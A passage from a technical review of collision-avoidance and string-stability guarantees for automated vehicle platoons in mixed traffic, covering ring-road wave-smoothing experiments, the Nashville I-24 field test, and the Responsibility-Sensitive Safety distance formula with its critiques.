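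The proof also requires very long headways. For the first simulation, with 20 followers and a speed limit of 36 km/h, the minimum was 4.58 seconds, and the simulation used 5. The second simulation used a more realistic 1.1 seconds at speeds up to about 88 km/h, with vehicles alternating between 2,600 and 400 kg. The theorem would require more than 385.7 seconds for that line of vehicles, which is about 7 kilometres at the starting speed of 18 m/s. Much of that headway is due to the heavy vehicles' weak engines, because the theorem also limits how far a follower may drop behind. But the braking step of the proof alone requires about 6.7 seconds, far longer than the gaps drivers keep.

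The simulations went better than the theory requires. In the second simulation, the leader braked to a stop at 5 m/s², and the smallest gap anywhere in the line was 0.30 metres. Trakas and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 2, 5, 20, 50 and 100 followers. The largest difference between any follower's speed and the leader's levelled off at 7.2 m/s with 5 or more followers in the first scenario, and at 21 m/s with 20 or more in the second. These differences are large partly because the vehicles at the back are still moving when the leader has stopped. The results are encouraging, but they cover two driving patterns and do not show that disturbances shrink along the line.

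In a further test, the leader braked at up to 9 m/s² from 18 m/s while the followers' braking force was limited to 0.6 times their weight. Trakas and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier one from Berger and Besselink's *String stability and guaranteed safety via funnel cruise control for vehicle platoons* (2024), whose safety proof assumes that the vehicle can always apply the commanded force. When its commands were capped at the same brake limits, the earlier controller took 0.13 seconds from the start of braking to leave the region where its formula is defined. The simulation stopped there with every gap still above 20 metres, so it shows that the proof had failed but not that a crash would have followed. The new controller completed the run with a smallest gap of 0.30 metres, though this test was also outside the conditions of its theorem.

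### When one vehicle in the line is a human

Both proofs make assumptions about every vehicle in the line.

| Subject | Invariant-set theorem | Braking-limit theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Front vehicle | Never reverses, and its speed does not jump | Never reverses, and keeps within known limits on speed and acceleration |
| Followers' controllers | The linear rule with $hk_v \ge 1$; constants may differ | The prescribed controller, with a long enough headway |
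| Brakes and engines | As strong as the rule requires | Known limits, with the weakest brakes at least equal to the strongest engine plus the worst slope and disturbance |
| Starting gaps | At least $r + cv$ | More than the headway distance plus the relative braking distance |
| Measurements | Exact and immediate | Exact and immediate |

If a human drives the fifth car in a line of ten, the four automated cars in front are still guaranteed not to hit the car ahead, because they respond only to what is in front of them. The sixth car keeps its guarantee too, because the human's car becomes the front vehicle of a new, shorter line. The invariant-set theorem holds as long as the human driver does not reverse. The braking-limit theorem also requires the driver to stay within the assumed speed and acceleration limits.

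But neither theorem covers the gap between the human and the fourth car. *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway* (2026) shows how such proofs are structured. It establishes which states are safe for one pair of vehicles under worst-case braking, then derives conditions under which the result extends, pair by pair, to the whole line. The result does not extend to a pair whose follower is human. The proof then guarantees only that no automated car runs into the vehicle ahead, rather than that nobody in the line collides, and the human can still hit the fourth car from behind.

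The string-stability result also no longer applies to the line as a whole when one of the drivers is human. Each automated car still has a gain of at most 1, but the human's gain may be higher, and the cars behind then receive a larger disturbance than the one that reached the human. The line is head-to-tail string stable if the automated cars damp disturbances enough to make up for this.

Guarantees that rely on radio are more fragile. Bekiaris-Liberis (2023), in *Robust String Stability and Safety of CTH Predictor-Feedback CACC*, proved that a constant-headway line can avoid collisions however long its brakes and engines take to respond, if the cars start far enough apart. In one of his examples, where the first follower travels twice as fast as the leader, a car at 20 m/s with a one-second headway needs a starting gap of at least 10 metres if it responds instantly and 20 metres if it responds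 after a second. Each car must predict its state past the delay, which requires the car ahead to transmit its commanded acceleration. A legacy car transmits nothing, so the proof does not apply to the automated car directly behind it. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) warns that even equipped cars in a string-stable line can collide when sudden braking is combined with lost radio packets.

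A human driver can also change the starting state at any moment by cutting in. When a driver travelling at 20 m/s moves in 10 metres ahead of the car that needs a 22-metre gap, that car is outside its invariant set. If the driver then holds a steady speed, the controller widens the gap again, halving the spacing error about every 1.4 seconds. But if the driver brakes hard in the first few seconds, the theorem does not apply.

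## How much can one automated car calm the human drivers around it?

An automated car with a gain well below 1 can make up for several human drivers whose gains are above 1. Researchers have tested this on a small circular track and on a motorway in Tennessee.

### Cars on a circle

In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues had about 20 people drive around a single-lane circle. The circle had no junctions or obstacles, but stop-and-go waves formed. A circle suits this kind of experiment because it has no last car, so a disturbance that grows from car to car comes back to the driver who started it and goes round again.

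Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, repeated the experiment with one car whose speed they could control. They placed 21 cars (22 in the last run) on a circle 260 metres around, which left gaps of about 7 metres. University of Arizona employees drove the other cars and were told to imagine rush-hour traffic, drive safely and "put an emphasis on catching up to the vehicle ahead" whenever a gap opened. These instructions kept the drivers from smoothing out the waves themselves, but may also have made the waves stronger than in everyday traffic.

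A camera at the centre tracked every car, and a device in each car recorded its fuel use. Waves appeared after 79, 55 and 161 seconds in the three runs. The researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds and then changed how the one car was driven.

All three strategies are based on holding the average speed of the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, a typical driver speeds up, catches the car ahead and brakes. A car that holds the average speed covers the same distance in the same time. The gap in front of it grows when the car ahead speeds away and shrinks when that car stops, so the drivers behind follow a car moving at a steady speed.

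The first controller, called FollowerStopper, receives a desired speed $U$ from an outside observer and drives at exactly that speed when the gap is large enough. It compares the gap with three thresholds:

$$s_k = s_k^0 + \frac{w^2}{2d_k}, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3.$$

Here $w$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, or zero if the gap is growing. The second term is the distance the car needs to lose that closing speed at a deceleration $d_k$. The standing distances $s_k^0$ are 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres, and the decelerations $d_k$ are 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m/s². The controller commands $U$ when the gap is above the largest threshold. As the gap shrinks to the middle threshold, the commanded speed falls to that of the car ahead (if that is below $U$), and it reaches zero by the smallest threshold. When the car is closing at 3 m/s, the thresholds are 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres, so it starts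 to slow down much earlier.

In the second run, a trained driver followed the same strategy by hand, at 14 and then 16 miles per hour. The third run used an automatic controller that needed no outside information. It averaged the car's own speed over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and aimed for that average, adding up to 1 m/s when the gap to the car ahead was large. When the gap was short, it matched that car's speed.

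| Measure, with the wave → under control | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Own average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

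These are large effects for one car in 21, and the second run shows that they come from how the car is driven rather than from automation itself. But each strategy had only one run, and the table gives the best interval under control. FollowerStopper did best at a desired speed of 7.5 m/s. At 8 m/s, its desired speed was higher than the traffic's speed, so the car kept catching up and braking, and a wave returned. The third controller didn't need a well-chosen speed, but a second wave formed while it was active. It never restored the traffic to its state before the first wave, when throughput was 2,160 vehicles per hour and fuel consumption was 17.7 litres per 100 km.

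Ring experiments also exaggerate the problem of stop-and-go waves. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that these experiments have about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as a real motorway, and that all the cars drive below 30 miles per hour. Fuel savings measured on a ring are therefore a poor guide to savings on the road.

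### Why one car can be enough

Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, proved that one automated car can stabilise a ring of any number of human drivers. They took a standard formula for human car-following and approximated it near steady traffic by a linear rule, which has the same form as the cruise controller analysed earlier. If the human drivers satisfy the energy condition $h^2k_p + 2hk_v \ge 2$, small disturbances do not grow on the ring. For the drivers simulated in the paper, the left-hand side is only 1.53, and their traffic breaks up into waves.

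One car can prevent this, as a simple case shows. Suppose the automated car ignores the car ahead and holds a constant 15 m/s. The human directly behind it now has a steady leader, so that human's car settles at its target gap. The next human then has a steady leader too, and so on around the ring. Each human may still amplify disturbances, but no disturbance gets past the automated car to begin a second lap.

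Control theorists call a system controllable if its inputs can steer it to any state, and stabilisable if whatever the inputs cannot steer is stable by itself. Zheng and colleagues showed that the ring is stabilisable but not controllable. The automated car cannot change the sum of all the gaps, because the length of the road fixes that sum. If the car takes a shorter gap, the human drivers' gaps must be longer in total.

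As well as smoothing traffic, an automated car can speed it up by following the car ahead more closely. This gives human drivers room to go faster but reduces the automated car's safety margin. In one simulation of 20 vehicles on a 400-metre ring, the automated car raised the steady speed from 15 to 16 m/s. According to the paper's formula for human drivers, each human needs 20.6 metres at the higher speed, which leaves 7.9 metres for the automated car, a time headway of half a second. The gap between real cars would be even shorter, because the model treats cars as points with no length.

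The theorem assumes that all the human drivers are identical, that nobody reacts late, and that the automated car knows the gap and speed of every car on the ring. In *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) dropped the first assumption. They proved that the ring can still be stabilised when drivers differ, under a condition that randomly chosen drivers satisfy with probability one. They also designed a controller for a car that receives information from only some of the others, though their proof does not guarantee that such a controller always exists.

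A stabilisable ring may also take a long time to settle. In simulations by Zheng and colleagues, one automated car could calm at most about 20 human drivers within 30 seconds. Adding a second automated car cut the settling time roughly in half.

### Head-to-tail string stability

On an open road, a disturbance passes each car only once, so the relevant criterion is head-to-tail string stability. A group of cars meets it if a disturbance is no larger when it leaves the group than when it entered. The group's gain is the product of the individual cars' gains.

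Take the human-like follower from the earlier example, whose gain at its worst frequency is 1.144 (1.14 after rounding). Five of them turn a ripple of 1 m/s into one of 1.96 m/s. An automated car with a gain of 0.5 at that frequency then reduces it to 0.98 m/s, so the group as a whole is just stable. With six human drivers the result is 1.12 m/s, and the group amplifies the disturbance. In general, an automated car with gain $g_A$ can offset at most

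$$n = \frac{-\ln g_A}{\ln g_H}$$

humans with gain $g_H$, rounded down. The condition must hold at every frequency that the human drivers amplify, so the frequency with the smallest $n$ sets the limit.

The order of the cars does not affect the product, but it does affect how much each driver has to slow down. If the automated car is last, all five humans drive through a growing wave, and the fifth slows nearly twice as much as the car at the front. If it is first, the wave starts at 0.5 m/s and grows back to 0.98 m/s by the fifth human. The automated car does not help anyone ahead of it in either case. Ring experiments cannot show this limit, because on a ring every car is eventually behind the automated car.

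The automated car also needs room to absorb the wave. If the speed of the car ahead swings by 1.96 m/s and the automated car's speed by only 0.98 m/s, the gap between them grows and shrinks. At the worst frequency of 0.49 radians per second, the gap must swing by at least 0.98/0.49 = 2 metres in each direction. Twenty humans would amplify the same ripple to 14.7 m/s, and the automated car would have to reduce it to 1 m/s. Its gap would then swing by at least 28 metres in each direction, more than the 22 metres it would normally keep at 20 m/s with a one-second headway, so it would have to drop back in advance to avoid hitting the car ahead.

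According to the abstract of Liu's 2022 talk at the University of Groningen, *On Structural and Safety Properties of Head-to-tail String Stability in Mixed Platoons*, head-to-tail string stability has safety limitations. A controller with three adjustable constants can achieve this stability, but it needs two more constants to improve safety. In Liu's simulations, the design balanced stability and safety about as well as more complex controllers.

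### How many humans per automated car?

In *Stabilizing traffic with autonomous vehicles*, Wu, Bayen and Mehta searched for the controller that could offset the most human drivers while keeping its own gap within set limits. They capped the control constants at values that passengers would find comfortable. For typical motorway drivers, they found that one automated car could stabilise up to 16 human drivers in all traffic conditions, so about 6% of cars would have to be automated, with the automated cars evenly spaced.

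The best controller did not respond to the gap at all. It adjusted its speed towards that of the car ahead with a strength of 0.103 per second and towards a fixed target speed with a strength of 0.2. If the car ahead slows by 3 m/s and stays at the lower speed, a car with this controller slows by only about 1 m/s and eventually runs into it. Wu and colleagues' limits on the gap apply to temporary disturbances, so they do not rule out this collision. The researchers acknowledge that ignoring the gap is unreasonable and could be unsafe in extreme situations. When they required some response to the gap, the optimisation produced the weakest response they allowed.

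In *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, Bahavarnia and Taha (2024) found that the number of human drivers one automated car can stabilise depends strongly on the limits placed on its controller. Without limits, the number is in theory unbounded. The maximum was 184 when each of three control constants had to lie between 0.01 and 2, and fell to about 5 when the range was narrowed to between 0.8 and 2.

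In terms of the cruise-control rule, the controller that handles 184 humans has a target headway of 199 seconds. Its gap in steady traffic would change by 199 metres for every 1 m/s change in speed, so it behaves almost like a car that holds a fixed speed regardless of what is ahead. It takes more than two minutes to correct half of an error in its gap. The controller that handles five humans has a target headway of 1.5 seconds, similar to an ordinary cruise control. Both calculations assume human drivers who each amplify a ripple by at most 2.4%. With drivers who amplify it by 14%, the number of humans each controller could handle would be much lower.

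Neither study includes reaction delay or measurement noise. Delay makes it harder to keep a driver's gain below 1, as the cruise-control tests showed, so each automated car would probably have more amplification to offset. Bahavarnia and Taha note that the theoretical result for one car and unlimited humans holds only without noise, because it relies on a controller that reacts very strongly to what it measures. Real drivers also vary their speed without any outside cause, and the drivers behind them amplify that variation before it reaches the next automated car. The figure of 16 humans is therefore better treated as an estimate for one set of idealised drivers than as a design rule.

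### The Nashville test

In November 2022, a group of American universities put 100 automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, called it the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway so far. The road carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go waves every weekday morning. On tall poles, 276 cameras record the path of every vehicle along a 4.2-mile stretch. The organisers expected automated cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic.

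Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analysed one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4 that ran its own controller in the third of four lanes. The controller used the measurements the car's standard cruise control already makes. It continually calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely if the car ahead braked to a standstill. The second brought it towards a target speed, which came either from a central server with data on traffic further ahead or from the recent average speed of the car in front. The third allowed for expected braking by the car in front, so the automated car could respond early and gently.

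The researchers compared the speeds of vehicles ahead of the automated car with those of vehicles behind it as a wave passed through. The variance was 19.6 m²/s² in the 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 in the 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. The ring results above are in standard deviations, and by that measure the reduction here is about 31%, compared with 50–81% on the ring. Within 200 metres of the car, the variance was 74% lower behind it than ahead.

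The effect also faded with distance. Oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the automated car, and the variance over the 1,400 metres behind it was 5% higher than over the same distance ahead. This is consistent with human drivers amplifying a disturbance again after the automated car has damped it. If cars in slow traffic are 20 metres apart, 600 metres holds about 30 of them, so each lane would need roughly one automated car in 30 to stay smooth throughout.

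Lane changes make the result harder to interpret. A driver who moves into the lane can start a new wave, while one who leaves it opens a gap that may absorb an existing wave, so lane changes could explain some of the calm behind the automated car. Hayat and colleagues also looked at the leftmost lane, which had no automated car, and found that the wave travelled through it undamped. They chose that lane because the automated car might have affected traffic in the adjacent one. But the leftmost lane may have different traffic, and one wave in each lane is a small sample.

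A close cut-in or very hard braking ahead could also switch the controller off, and it could start only above 20 miles per hour. After a shutoff, the driver restored a suitable gap manually. When traffic was too slow to restart the controller, the driver followed its commands while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored them on a computer. The front sensor also lost the car ahead several times, which could have made the controller overestimate the gap, so the designers added a rule for these cases.

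The study is good evidence that one car can smooth a traffic wave locally on a real motorway. It does not show how much the fleet of 100 cars improved traffic overall, because it covers only one car and one wave in detail.

Ji and colleagues used nine weeks of data from the same cameras to estimate the most that smoothing could achieve. They reconstructed vehicle paths from the measured speeds and calculated a smoother version of each path, with the same start, end and travel time. Other researchers' smoothing methods can require gaps of up to 320 metres, so Ji and colleagues limited how far the smoother path could fall behind the original to about 160 metres. Under that limit, passenger cars would emit 9.8–14.1% less carbon dioxide, depending on the lane, and trucks could save about twice as much. These figures are a benchmark rather than a measured result. The method uses the whole of each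 recorded path, whereas a real controller has to predict what the traffic will do, and the calculation does not include drivers who cut into the larger gaps.

### Fewer waves and fewer collisions

Smoother traffic should give drivers fewer occasions to brake late, and hard braking on the ring fell by 74–99%, which supports this. But none of these experiments measured crash risk, and they involved far too little driving to capture events as rare as serious accidents. The ring runs lasted no more than ten minutes each at about 7 m/s, and the Nashville results come from 40 minutes of one morning.

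The ring experiment also relied on precautions separate from the controller. Stern and colleagues told drivers to steer out of the circle if a situation became unsafe. The controlled car drove half a car's width further out than the others, so that the driver behind it had room to swerve.

The theory offers even less protection against collisions. Wu and colleagues point out that stability in their sense does not rule them out. Bahavarnia and Taha write that stability automatically prevents collisions in nearly steady traffic. That claim is reasonable for very small disturbances but does not cover emergency braking. Zheng and colleagues simulated one vehicle slowing from 15 to 5 m/s in two seconds, and gave every vehicle a separate emergency brake to avoid crashes. When the slowing vehicle was a short distance ahead of the automated car, the automated car had to brake hard under every strategy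 they tried.

Only the Nashville controller came with a proof about collisions. The proof shows that the automated car will not hit the car ahead if it starts at a safe distance, both cars' maximum braking is known and nobody makes an unsafe lane change. The smoothing strategy makes that last condition harder to meet, because it leaves a large gap that other drivers may move into. Ji and colleagues report that this happened in earlier field tests, and that impatient drivers behind the automated car also followed it too closely. The proof does not rule out those drivers hitting the automated car from behind.

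## What can an agent promise about the actor ahead?

The proof for the Nashville controller covers only the gap in front of the car. Most worst-case guarantees in traffic are also limited to that gap, because a driver controls the distance to the car ahead far better than the distance to anyone else.

### Why no car can be absolutely safe

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. They describe a car boxed in on a motorway that has no absolutely safe action.

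Even with an empty road behind it, the middle car can't always avoid a collision by braking. Suppose a neighbour exactly alongside, 1.5 metres away, swerves towards it with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². The neighbour reaches it after one second. If the middle car brakes at 8 m/s² from the first instant, it drops back only 4 metres in that time, less than its own length, so the neighbour still hits it. With a reaction delay of half a second, it drops back only 1 metre.

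Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) sums up what drivers may expect of each other in five rules. A driver must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on the right of way. A driver must also take care where the view is limited, and avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another. The rule against hitting the car ahead has the simplest mathematics and the strongest proof.

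### The safe distance

The follower needs enough room to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it is assumed to, and if the follower itself happens to be accelerating at that moment. The minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping.

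| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $v$, $v_l$ | Speeds of the follower and the car ahead | 30 m/s (108 km/h) each |
| $\rho$ | Longest time the follower takes to start braking | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\max}$ | Hardest the follower may accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| $b$ | Weakest braking the follower promises afterwards | 6 m/s² |
| $b_l$ | Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | 8 m/s², 10 m/s² or unlimited |

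With these illustrative values, which do not come from any regulation, the follower travels 15.25 metres before it brakes and 80.1 metres while braking from 31 m/s, about 95 metres in all. A car ahead that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after about 56 metres, so the follower needs a gap of about 39 metres.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$, and the follower must then make a proper response. For the first $\rho$ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than $a_{\max}$. After that it must brake at $b$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay stopped. Hasuo points out that this rule reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now from two speeds and a distance.

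### Why the follower never hits the car ahead

The proof is easiest to follow through the cars' stopping points. Let $x$ be the position of the follower's front bumper and $x_l$ that of the leader's rear bumper. If each car braked at its assumed rate from now on, they would come to rest at

$$x + \frac{v^2}{2b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_l + \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}.$$

The follower's stopping point cannot move forward while the follower brakes at $b$ or harder, and the leader's cannot move back while the leader brakes at $b_l$ or less and does not reverse. So if the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's when the braking starts, it stays behind. The follower's stopping point can advance only during the response time, and the formula for $d_{\min}$ already includes the furthest it can go.

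It remains to check that the cars do not touch before they stop. They can touch only while the gap is shrinking, when the follower is at least as fast as the leader. The formula assumes that the follower also brakes less hard ($b < b_l$), so from that moment it needs more distance to stop than the leader does. It can therefore stop behind the leader only if its front bumper is already behind the leader's rear bumper.

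Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole journey by induction. The journey starts safely because a follower does not set off into a gap that is too small. From any safe moment, a collision can happen only after the gap has shrunk to $d_{\min}$. The proper response then prevents a collision until the gap is safe again, or until the follower has stopped and waits for the gap to open. Either way, the follower is back at a safe moment, and the same argument applies again for as long as it drives.

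The machine-checked proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* uses the order of the stopping points as its invariant. The paper also proves that if the gap is any smaller than $d_{\min}$, the worst behaviour the assumptions permit ends in a collision, so a designer who wants a shorter gap has to change an assumption. The proof does not carry over directly to sideways movement, because a car can change its sideways direction without first stopping, and the paper leaves that case to future work.

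### What the margin costs

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the car ahead might brake. The table assumes that all cars are 5 metres long, travel at 30 m/s and keep exactly the minimum gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Gap | Time headway | Cars per hour per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 39 m | 1.3 s | 2,450 |
| 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1.7 s | 1,950 |
| Unlimited (it may stop instantly) | 95 m | 3.2 s | 1,080 |

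Raising the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by a fifth, and allowing for an instant stop reduces it by more than half. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe that last case as treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. An agent could also drive more slowly. With a 39-metre gap, it can stop behind a car that halts instantly if both were driving at no more than about 64 km/h.

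The two-second rule taught in driving schools gives a gap of 60 metres at this speed. With the response time and brakes in the example, a follower at that distance can avoid hitting a leader that brakes at up to 12.7 m/s², which is harder than most road cars can brake. The gap is too short if the leader hits something solid. Hasuo excludes such events with what he calls a "no comet" assumption. Nobody would hold the follower responsible if a comet struck the car ahead and stopped it instantly.

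Suppose the follower keeps the 39-metre gap, which assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the leader brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case the rule permits, the follower hits the leader at about 42 km/h. If the leader stops instantly, the impact is at about 94 km/h. The larger margin protects against a rare but very severe crash, but it always reduces the number of cars the lane can carry.

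### If every driver obeys, and if only the agent does

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen on a multi-lane road if every car gives the proper response, both lengthwise and sideways. They call this outcome utopia. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) list what could still go wrong: failed hardware, objects the sensors miss, software bugs and acts of God. They estimate that such failures would occur in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations and conclude that at least 99% of accidents would disappear. The 1% figure is an assumption about reliability, not a measurement.

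The same paper proposes building the rule into cars with human drivers. Today's automatic emergency braking acts when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below one or two seconds. A car at 36 km/h that is only 0.01 m/s faster than the car ahead could therefore follow 3 centimetres behind it without triggering the system. The proposed system would act as soon as the gap became unsafe and would brake gradually, to avoid alarming the driver or surprising the one behind. Gradual braking requires a longer gap. If braking takes two seconds to reach 6 m/s², the follower in the earlier example needs 48 metres instead of 39, even with no response delay. Drivers could also switch the system off, so it would not remove every legacy actor from the road.

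The guarantee about the car ahead holds even when only the agent follows the rule. The car ahead only has to brake no harder than $b_l$ and not reverse. It does not have to know the rule or keep a safe distance from anyone. Most human drivers meet these conditions without trying, so the guarantee is unusually well suited to mixed traffic.

The other RSS guarantees depend more on what the neighbour does. When two cars approach each other in one lane, the safe distance is enough only if both brake. With the example's figures, a car at 20 m/s needs 47 metres to stop, so two cars at that speed need 94 metres between them. If the other driver keeps going at 20 m/s, the agent brakes as it promised and they still collide at a closing speed of about 100 km/h. Sideways safety also depends on both cars ceasing to drift towards each other, so the boxed-in car has no protection from a neighbour who ignores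 the rules.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* suggests one way to drive among people who may not cooperate. Its main planner assumes cooperation, for example that another driver will let the car through a narrow stretch first, and checks whether that driver is behaving as assumed. A second planner runs in parallel to make sure the car always has a fallback in which it does not cause a collision.

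### Drivers who move into the gap

A safe following gap is often large enough for another car to enter. Suppose a driver moves into the middle of the agent's 39-metre gap at the same speed, leaving 17 metres in front of the agent. Under RSS the intruder is at fault, because the cars were already too close lengthwise when its sideways movement made the situation dangerous. But if the intruder immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the agent can hit it at a relative speed of about 34 km/h.

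If the intruder holds its speed instead, the agent must slow by about 4 m/s to make the shorter gap safe. After the half-second response, this takes roughly two-thirds of a second of braking at 6 m/s². The agent has reason to brake more gently, since firm braking may surprise the driver behind, but doing so lengthens the exposed period.

A larger margin can make these episodes more frequent, and drivers did cut in ahead of wave-smoothing cars. The 95-metre gap in the example has room for two more cars, with 28 metres between each car and the next. If two cars moved in, an agent that had allowed for an instant stop would be closer to the car ahead than one that had assumed 8 m/s² and kept its 39-metre gap. The first agent would have no guarantee until it dropped back. At 30 m/s, letting in one car and restoring a 39-metre gap would delay it by only about 1.5 seconds.

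How often this happens depends on the nearby drivers, which the formula does not account for. The safest gap in practice may therefore be shorter than the gap that protects against the worst driver ahead, but the difference can only be measured with traffic data.

### Brakes, ice and sensors

The most detailed examination of the formula is *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), from a project funded by Intel, then the owner of Mobileye. The paper confirmed the formula for common situations but found an error when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the agent drives at 30 m/s towards a lorry that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 3 m/s². With the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 28.7 metres. The agent's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, but the agent would hit the lorry before reaching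 it. The paper's corrected formula gives the distance needed, 31.7 metres. The original proof avoids the error by assuming $b < b_l$, so the correction matters when a designer relies on the leader's weak brakes.

Koopman and colleagues also explain why any single value of $b_l$ is hard to defend. Few cars can brake harder than about 10 m/s², but better tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of the driver's leg can raise the figure. The agent's own $b$ is also uncertain, because brakes overheat and get wet, and tyres wear down. The two cars may be on different surfaces. Koopman and colleagues describe a leader braking in cleared wheel tracks while the follower, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

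The calculated safe gap between two cars travelling at 25 m/s is about 40 metres with good brakes on a dry road, but about 695 metres if the follower is on ice and the leader is not. A car that never allowed for the icy case would have no safety guarantee in winter, but always keeping the longer gap would make it useless in summer.

Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into small regions, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. The safe gap in each region covers the worst case there. The car chooses its region from evidence such as temperature, maps and weather reports, and becomes more cautious before it reaches a bridge that may have frozen. Each proof remains exact, but the overall promise now depends on the probability that the car chooses the right region. A car that discovers the ice only when it starts to slide has no time to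 widen the gap by another 650 metres. The paper leaves the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

Sensors also add errors. If the agent measures the leader's speed as 30 m/s when it is really 29, the gap it calculates is 3.7 metres too short. A fixed allowance can cover small errors like this, but Koopman and colleagues note that a run of wildly wrong readings is always possible, and a car has too little time to average over many measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this with redundancy, requiring at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. They argue that because both subsystems would have to fail together, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough to validate them, rather than the billion hours that a purely statistical proof would need. The argument is sound if the failures are independent, but heavy snow or low sun could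 affect several sensors at once, and 100,000 hours may contain few examples of that.

### What the rules leave unclear

The distance formula is precise, but the five rules around it are in everyday language. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated some of the rules into a formal logic of obligation and found that the obvious translations were wrong.

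A literal version of the rule against hitting the car ahead requires a car to avoid a collision even when someone else's mistake has made it unavoidable, which no controller can do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the duty to one of not deliberately causing the collision. The right-of-way rule forbids drivers to take priority but doesn't require that anyone be given it, so traffic could obey the rule by standing still forever. One formal version also required a car sliding through a wet junction to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas considered the rules on limited visibility and on avoiding other people's accidents too vague to formalise.

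Better drafting can fix most of these faults. A more serious objection is that RSS assigns responsibility one pair of cars at a time. This keeps the calculation manageable, since the car can work out an acceleration limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest, but it also means that a car has no duty to prevent accidents between others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a driver whose repeated braking makes the next car brake, until a third car runs into the second. Under their formalisation, RSS permits an agent to contribute to such a crash even when it could easily avoid doing so. This is a realistic concern because braking can grow more severe as it passes back along a line of cars, even when the agent that started it keeps a safe gap.

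### Blameless but not safe

Hasuo argues that uncertainty about liability has been holding back automated driving, and that RSS would remove that uncertainty, because a manufacturer would not be liable for a crash if its car had kept the rules. Settling liability this way would help manufacturers, insurers and courts, but it would not help the people in a car that kept the rules and still crashed.

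The fifth rule is the best available answer to this objection. When another driver fails to respond properly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require the agent to look for an evasive manoeuvre and carry it out if one exists. If a car drifts into the agent's lane, for example, the agent must brake or move aside even though the other driver is at fault.

This duty is weaker than the promise about the car ahead. The agent plans its manoeuvre assuming that the other car will continue its current motion, but a driver who has just noticed the mistake may well change speed or direction. The manoeuvre must also respect the agent's duties to everyone else on the road. Read literally, this rule forbids a swerve that would bring the agent slightly too close to a third car, even if the alternative is a serious crash. If no permitted manoeuvre exists, the agent has met its obligations even though the collision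 happens. A fair test of an RSS car would therefore count all its crashes and injuries, including those that were someone else's fault.

### Who decides what is foreseeable

The minimum assumptions in IEEE 2846 cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, according to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), but they do not set the values in the formula. For example, a designer must assume some maximum braking for the car ahead, though the standard does not specify whether to use 8 or 10 m/s².

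A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, is a guide to making that choice. According to IEEE (2024), it covers how to find reasonable values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check them against what the safety model then does. An amendment to the original standard, 2846a, followed in 2025, and IEEE lists no further projects for the working group. The group says that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

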